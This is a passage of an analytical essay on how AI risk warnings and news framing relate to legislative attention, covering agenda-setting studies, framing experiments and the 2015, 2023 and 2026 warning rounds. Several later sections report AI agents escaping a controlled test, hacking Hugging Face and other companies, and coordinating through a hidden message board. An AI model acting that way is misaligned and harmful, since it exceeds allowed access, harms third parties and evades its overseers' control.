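Research on subjects other than AI has far more data. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 650,000 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from 36 news outlets and four samples of the public. Software sorted the tweets into topics, and the researchers kept the 46 that were political issues, such as gun violence, student debt and Ebola. They then ran a vector autoregression on daily figures, using the previous seven days to predict each day.

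The table shows the increase in Congress's attention to an issue, in percentage points added up over 15 days, after a group's attention to it rose by ten points for one day.

| Group whose attention jumped | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| The party's own supporters | About 3 | About 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| People who follow major news outlets | 2.25 | 1.75 |
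| General public (random users) | 2 | 1.5 |

Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it. Republican supporters, for instance, raised their own attention by only about one point after a jump of about ten points in Congress. Barberá and colleagues conclude that politicians rarely follow the general public, mainly because ordinary users pay so little attention to politics that a ten-point jump hardly ever happens. Yet they estimate that the general public's effect is at least half that of party supporters. The media's effect was stronger still, and shifts in coverage predicted what politicians did next better than politicians predicted coverage.

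Schiff says his result partly contradicts this study, since he did find a role for the public. The two results are compatible if #AI users are an attentive minority rather than the public at large. Schiff describes them as probably younger, more male, better educated and more likely to engage politically than the general population. Barberá and colleagues also have daily data, which give them a much better chance of seeing who moved first, though they too warn that their analysis can't establish causes.

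In Europe, too, parliaments tend to follow the press. *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016) compared 97,634 parliamentary questions with front-page or radio news in seven countries between 1995 and 2011. Coverage influenced the questions more than the questions influenced coverage, mostly through opposition parties, which can use bad news against the government. The effect on the opposition was larger where a single party governed, because there was only one party to blame.

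This could help to explain why opposition parties put more emphasis on AI's threats to work in the speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied. But Vliegenthart and colleagues had no category for AI. It would have fallen under science, technology and communications, which took up 3% of the news and 2% of the parliamentary questions. They also call such questions a symbolic activity with no direct effect on policy.

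Claims that news leads to legislation need more caution. Sheshadri and Hang (2018), in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, report that the volume and framing of news predict both public attention and federal laws. They measured public attention with yearly Google Trends figures, which begin in 2004, so they could have had at most 14 data points per subject. With so few points, a lag test can easily show a pattern that is only a coincidence. The test also shows only that one series helps to predict another, which is weaker evidence than the causal link claimed in the title requires.

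### Since ChatGPT

Nobody appears to have repeated Schiff's three-way test with data from after 2022. The newer studies look at politicians alone. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a conference paper from April 2026, adds the president but compares him only with Congress. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines how frames developed in the legislatures of the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024.

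The European Parliament provides a rough test of the press's influence. If members took their narratives about AI from the news, those narratives should have changed after ChatGPT's launch, when coverage surged and grew more alarmed. According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives in parliamentary documents stayed remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024. The Parliament was already working on the AI Act when ChatGPT launched, and the draft law may have already settled how members discussed AI. News coverage could have more influence on a legislature that isn't considering a bill.

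One American account suggests that a single article can get lawmakers' attention. A former congressional staffer, writing for IDDP, an institute at George Washington University that studies data and democracy, recalls Kevin Roose's column about his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on the front page of the *New York Times* in February 2023. The staffer had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". Within weeks, many news outlets were reporting that Congress had fallen behind on AI. A test based on weekly article totals would count that column the same as a product review.

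Even if lawmakers take up AI when the public does, they may not share the public's view of it. In a May 2026 poll (Fox News, 2026), 83% of Democratic voters and 77% of Republican voters gave priority to protecting the public interest. By contrast, the #AI tweets of 2017 to 2019 mentioned innovation almost four times as often as ethics, so a Congress that followed those users closely would have heard from an unusually enthusiastic group.

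George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) summarises research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on formal consultations about AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, and officials rarely showed whether the replies had changed anything.

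## Experiments on what extinction and other frames do to people

Experiments can show how an article affects its readers because researchers randomly assign who reads what. Weekly totals can't show that effect, though they can show that two groups talked about AI at the same time. Many experiments on AI frames bear on a dispute over extinction warnings, which some critics say distract people from the harms AI already causes.

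### The distraction dispute

Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who study AI's effects on society, made this objection in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. The journal *Nature* made it the same year in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee likewise said that apocalyptic fears, which it called exaggerated, must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

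In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, makes the critics' case by contrasting AI executives with tobacco executives. When evidence against cigarettes mounted in 1953, tobacco executives asked for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about a far larger future harm, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

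Kayser-Bril points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the extinction talk caused the retreat. He doubts that executives planned this together, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

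Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They argue that a focus on runaway machines, even in good faith, takes time, money and regulatory effort away from problems such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its text referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

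The bill fits the claim that extinction talk steers legislation towards the future. It fits much less well with the claim that such talk serves the companies, because the bill would have required them to test their models and made them legally liable.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the critics by splitting their argument into three steps. First, extinction talk has to produce some effect, such as more hype and investment. Second, the effect has to come from that talk rather than something else. Third, it has to take attention away from present harms. The second step looks weak for investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The third is also doubtful, since companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands. However, the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation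 while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues, more optimistically, that concern about one danger makes people more open to others, though it accepts that distraction sometimes happens. Articles on both short-term and long-term risks became more common in the Swedish opinion pages in 2023, which is consistent with this view. But total coverage of AI was also growing, so both could have risen even if each new extinction article displaced one about bias.

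### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

The most direct test is in Hoes and Gilardi (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate ones such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that no group's headlines would sound more sensational than another's.

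Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI is of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Not every study asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines raised fear of extinction. Participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing.

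| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

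The last column corrects for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true.

Six of the seven changes go in the opposite direction from what critics predict, although only the first is still significant after the correction. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, where people who had read about the end of humanity rated the impact of present harms lower, as critics fear. That result narrowly misses the significance threshold.

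The third study did not repeat it. The published p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the plausible range for that study is:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

That makes a large drop unlikely. But weighting the two studies equally gives an average of −0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small drop remains possible. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm, as is the claim in its discussion that exposure to extinction warnings does not reduce concern for immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi's more cautious statement at the end of the results, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, fits the numbers better.

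Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd, because anyone who took the question literally would surely rate human extinction as far worse than a biased hiring tool. The ratings may reflect how seriously people took each scenario as much as how bad it would be, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the impact results in either direction.

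### What a rating scale cannot test

A participant rating risks can give every danger a nine, but an editor who runs a front-page story on superintelligence has to leave something else out, and a committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. They also measured opinion right after participants saw five headlines, whereas people who follow the news have seen such warnings for years.

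The critics' stronger argument is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing for an effect on institutions would mean following a legislature or a funding agency over time and recording its work on discrimination separately from its work on loss of control.

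Gilardi went a step beyond the data when he told the University of Zurich press office that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The advice is reasonable, but an experiment on readers cannot show whether a busy parliament can follow it.

### Whole articles about benefits and risks

Five headlines are not much to read. An American experiment in May 2024 instead used a full mock news article of just over 400 words. One version praised what AI could do for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described its dangers in the same areas. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows the changes relative to that group on seven-point scales.

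| Opinion | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation is important | No significant change | +0.21 |

Bad news changed people's opinions more than good news did. Readers of the risks article also became less confident that science solves problems and more likely to say that scientists should understand every possible problem before releasing more AI.

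The comparison with the control group is flawed, though, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. The control group finished with 1,330 people, against 829 for the benefits article and 877 for the risks article. People who spent longer reading may have had different views of AI from the start. Comparing the two article groups is safer, since both faced the same rule. They ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's expected effects.

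The risks article also combined surveillance, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write, so its effect can't be attributed to any one danger. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to isolating extinction. Some participants read one sentence on AI's dangers, which ended by saying it "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. One sentence may have been too short to change anyone's mind, or participants may have heard the warning before.

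### Emails to state legislators

Lawmakers rarely take part in experiments, so the field experiment by Schiff and Schiff is unusual. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators, which was all of them. Each received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to an online seminar on AI. Two things varied:

- The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or basic background on the think tank.
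- The frame was either technological competition or ethics.

One story described growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another told of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error. Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the linked material, registered for the seminar or attended it.

Compared with the background emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The difference is small, so a story probably works about as well as a fact sheet, even on a technical subject. Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators responded equally to the ethics and competition frames, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed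 any AI law.

The percentages are relative. If 3% of legislators clicked on the background email, for example, a 34% increase would bring that to 4%. The background email offered only a link to the think tank's website, so part of the gain may come from giving people something more interesting to click on. Clicks also measure curiosity, and a legislator who opened the story about Williams might still vote to let police use facial recognition.

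None of the emails warned of extinction. Schiff and Schiff sent them a year before ChatGPT was released, when few state legislators would have heard such a warning.

### Which messages make people act

Campaigners want people not just to worry about AI but to sign petitions, write to their representatives and vote accordingly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warning of extinction is a poor way to prompt such action, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

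To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 on 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act. The average respondent saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The abstract says that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results respondents aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

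Some message must come last in any ranking, so the method cannot show that extinction messages fail to move people, only that respondents expected the others to move them more. Wording also affected the results. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme, and extinction was judged on only three messages. All four researchers work for advocacy or campaign organisations, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanation applies to AI. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about work but seldom saw it as a political matter and tended to think that retraining was up to them, which complicates the result on jobs.

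Trippenbach and colleagues still want governments to guard against catastrophe. They propose to win public support by focusing on nearer harms, then steer that support towards safety testing, audits and legal liability, which would help against both kinds of danger. This reverses the distraction argument, because attention to present harms would help the campaign against extinction. They admit that the campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

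A ranking exercise is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, in which each group reads about only one harm. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, sought funding for such a trial, with eight groups, in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. By March 2026 it had tested 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

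Extinction ranked last in both tests, and the finding is more credible because they used different methods in different countries. Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, so it can't show whether they would have ranked above jobs there too.

The index appears to set the top frame at 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved 14% of people, or a seventh as many as the top frame did. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post does not break the signatures down by what people had read. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though angry participants may have been readier to act before the trial began.

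The post also compares a PauseAI protest in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so these numbers are a poor way to compare the two causes. The post reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The post credits its figures to the Seismic Foundation, where two of those researchers work.

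A message can start with nearby harms and still include extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants registered their reactions to messages in real time. One narrative worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so they can't show that the order made the difference. But the story of the escaped model may give people an actual event to picture, which extinction warnings had lacked.

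Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any change in the attendees' views is a poor guide to how the same argument would affect the general public, because they had chosen to attend and Soares co-wrote the book.

Legislators may also respond differently from the public. The LessWrong post expresses doubts about extinction as a public message, but credits a three-person team at ControlAI with using it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. No experiment has compared that approach with a message about jobs or children. An extinction warning that fails to recruit the public may still work in a private meeting, because a member of parliament can act on a briefing alone, without having to persuade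 anyone to march.

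## Three rounds of warnings, in 2015, 2023 and 2026, and what legislatures did next

Public warnings about AI have come in three large rounds since the mid-2010s, in 2015, 2023 and 2026. No experiment can test whether they led to legislation, so the next best evidence is the order of events. If lawmakers began work only after a warning, the warning may have prompted them, but if they already had a draft, something else prompted the work or at least contributed. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute was involved in all of them.

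### 2015: a letter to governments that were already talking

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the institute released a letter in which more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. They thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and so cheap to copy that terrorists and dictators would soon have them. They also worried that a military arms race could turn the public against the whole field of AI. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed too, and many headlines were about them. Killer robots took up a larger share of American AI news that year than in any other year up to 2020.

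Diplomacy on autonomous weapons began before the letter. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November the members of a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons, which already bans blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and their experts met in May 2014 and April 2015. In December 2016 the member states replaced these informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. The letter may have helped, but by then the campaign had also been lobbying the same diplomats for three and a half years.

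After that, the campaigners timed their publicity to the diplomats' meetings. Musk and 115 other founders and specialists published their letter on 21 August 2017, the day the new group was due to meet for the first time. The UN had cancelled that meeting because several states hadn't paid their dues. The short film *Slaughterbots* came out on 12 November 2017, the day before the rescheduled meeting opened. In it, a company boss shows off palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire an explosive into the skull, and swarms of them then kill senators and students. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who later testified to the Senate, appears at the end to say that the technology's components already exist. Millions of people watched the film, but the publicity was at least as much a response to the talks as a cause of them.

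National legislatures responded late and did little. The European Parliament voted by 566 to 47 for an international ban on autonomous weapons on 12 September 2018, more than three years after the letter, but the resolution was non-binding. The British government had said in April 2015 that existing law was sufficient, and it kept that position after the letter. In August 2018 the US Congress set up a commission on AI and national security. In its final report in 2021, the commission advised against joining a global ban, partly because Russia and China would probably ignore one. By then, the concern had shifted from the weapons themselves to the risk that a rival would have better ones.

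The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots in January 2015, half a year before the letter, mainly to study who should pay when a robot causes damage. The resulting resolution, of 16 February 2017, included a model licence asking designers to build in "kill switches". The European Commission didn't turn that into law, but the phrase appeared in an American bill nine years later.

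Killer robots took up a shrinking share of press coverage, according to CSET's figures, but the UN talks continued. The experts at the talks agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019. Ten years after the letter, they were still discussing the wording of a possible agreement.

### 2023: warnings without an accident

The pause letter of 22 March 2023, signed by Musk, Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. It asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The one-sentence statement of 30 May warned only of extinction, which it ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no remedy, it was easy to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and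 Anthropic did so.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, which *The New York Times* reported on 1 May, came between the two. Reporters now had a celebrated scientist, company chiefs who agreed with him and a product that readers could try, but no accident to report. No AI system had done anything that spring comparable to the hacking of 2026, so 2023 is the best test of whether warnings alone can move governments.

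Britain is the clearest case of a government changing course in 2023. On 29 March, a week after the pause letter, the government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new law for the time being. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards mentioned existential threats. On 7 June, ten weeks after the white paper, he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. Private persuasion is at least as plausible an explanation for the change as the public warnings, because Sunak met the company heads six days before the extinction statement. Hosting a summit also offered Britain a leading role after Brexit.

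The other two cases are weaker. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since April 2021. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were negotiating it responded to the pause letter on 17 April by calling for a world summit rather than a pause. When the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in her speech of 13 September, the law she was praising had been in progress for more than two years.

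The US Senate held its first hearing on AI oversight on 16 May, two weeks after the news about Hinton. In June Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. Neither proposal became law, and Lieu and Hawley both returned to the issue in 2026.

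At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test such models. While the delegates met, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London that joined the dispute over whether warnings of existential risk distract from present harms. She questioned what the word "existential" should cover, asking about a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?"

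So the warnings in 2023 did lead governments to act, at least in Britain, through meetings, institutes and voluntary promises. No government adopted the pause proposed in the March letter, perhaps partly because a pause would have cost companies money and a summit didn't. The heads of the leading companies had signed only the statement that asked nothing specific of them.

### 2024 and 2025: from safety to security and speed

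The retreat began before Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2024 Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published the roadmap that came out of his closed forums. Its main proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research to keep America ahead. Later that month, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the time MPs debated AI safety in December 2025.

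In 2025 several governments moved away from the word "safety". France called its summit of 10 and 11 February an "AI Action Summit". The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and wanted to talk about opportunity instead. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

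Warnings about extinction and warnings about present harms both lost ground to competition and national security. The British institute kept testing models for dangerous capabilities under its new name, so some of the worry behind Bletchley survived, but concern about bias fared worse.

Trump's election explains much of the change. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025, probably explains some of it. No catastrophe had followed the warnings, either. People who had heard in 2023 that a pause was urgent then saw two years of useful products, which looked to them like a reason, good or bad, to stop listening.

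But the argument from competition did not always succeed. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would let China win the race. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the final revolt, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Objections based on present harms, backed by state governments and parents' groups, had blocked a measure, which warnings of catastrophe had not done. In December Trump tried again with an executive order limiting state rules, citing national and economic security, Gizmodo reported.

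Campaigners in the United States and Britain remained active and had a remedy ready before the 2026 round of warnings. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In Britain, as the Lords debates showed, ControlAI was already helping members with their speeches.

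### July 2026: a hack and a bill that was already written

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Date stamp on the text of Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
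| 16 September | Date set for Sanders's private briefing for senators |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee hears testimony on superintelligence |
| 5 October | New York City Council holds a hearing with Coxon |
| 18 November | House Democrats elect Lieu to their leadership |

The third round began with an actual incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. More than a thousand agents took part, looking for the answers to an assignment and coordinating through a hidden message board they had set up. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked the next day whether the incident would finally lead to regulation. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there,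 told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll to find the story.

Two days after the disclosure, Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill addresses the hack, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. The sponsors could conceivably have heard something earlier, since Hugging Face had itself reported a break-in by an AI agent in the week before that announcement. Even so, a 15-page bill with its own appeals procedure is unlikely to have been written so quickly in response.

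Lieu's office gave another reason, which fits the dates better. Earlier in the year the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu argued that Washington had improvised with a trade instrument that nobody designed for AI emergencies. His bill would supply a procedure:

- Companies that sell access to the most expensive systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
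- They would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department's secretary could then order action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.
- A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, and an appeal to the secretary within 48 hours wouldn't suspend the order.

The incidents that count include sabotage of a shutdown command, ten or more deaths, at least $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended.

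The bill might not even have applied to the hack. The incidents it lists must all occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in the middle of a test. The sponsors could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It also covers only companies that offer a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, while the attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. On a strict reading, even a newly launched model would be exempt until its second year, though the department could change the definitions. The Kill Switch Act didn't originate with the Hugging Face hack, and would surely have been written differently if it had, but the hack gave its sponsors a reason to introduce it that week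 and reporters a reason to notice.

The bill's supporters included ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, had testified at the 2025 hearing on China. Organisations that had warned of human extinction for years now mostly emphasised American competitiveness. Beall said that brakes let cars go fast and that the bill would let American AI accelerate. The Future of Life Institute's spokesman called shutdown powers necessary "to guarantee American leadership in AI". Only ControlAI's Connor Leahy mentioned human extinction, saying that more work remained to address it.

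Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models, too, had hacked other companies during security tests. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August, Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led dozens of lawmakers in demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, he said the companies' executives had not answered most of his questions.

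### September 2026: who was first

Sanders had already cited warnings of catastrophe in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The first finding in its 24 March draft was that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophic consequences. The bill's conditions concerned electricity prices, climate change and lost jobs, as well as government review of new systems.

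On 3 September Sanders and Casar went further, announcing legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had written rules. Sanders's office gave the summer's hacks as the reason in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the much milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance.

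Coxon's post came five days later. He had trained models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic, and he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had talked to the press before posting. The Daily Wire, which considered the alarm hysterical, noted that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about his resignation that Tuesday evening. Then Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

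Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published on 9 September, counted more than 110 million views of the post and described millions of people discovering that researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. The American push for a superintelligence ban began before that coverage. Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Casar had "introduced" the bill on 3 September, although their own announcement calls it forthcoming.

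It is harder to settle why this warning spread and earlier ones didn't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million. Both men said much the same thing as Coxon. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Polls moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in one survey thought rapid construction was a bad thing. His other explanation is a cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because it keeps appearing. A cascade can start almost by accident and spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether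 he is right.

Both explanations are reasonable, but they give too little weight to the events of July. By September 2026, readers had seen news of a system slipping out of its makers' control, which readers in 2024 had to imagine. PBS used the two companies' incidents to explain Coxon's resignation. Hubinger's reply probably mattered too, since he still worked at the company. The critics also had some reason to suspect marketing. Axios noted that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or an advertisement, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public.

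### What Congress did with the alarm

Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week. Lichtenberg describes the response as immediate and bipartisan, unlike the response to earlier episodes. Solender reports that mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans spoke up, and that congressional leaders showed little urgency. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Yet the committee he chairs, which handles technology, had no AI hearing scheduled for the next four months, according to a policy expert quoted by Common Dreams, and its priority was a bill on college sports.

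The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

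Sanders held his private briefing. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Hinton; Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack; and Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute and had helped to organise the letters of 2015 and 2023. A week later Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, require approval before any advanced system reaches the public, and ban "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. The announcement of 3 September already contained nearly all of the bill's proposals, including prison terms of up to 20 years. Coxon's post brought the proposal a larger audience but seems to have changed little in it.

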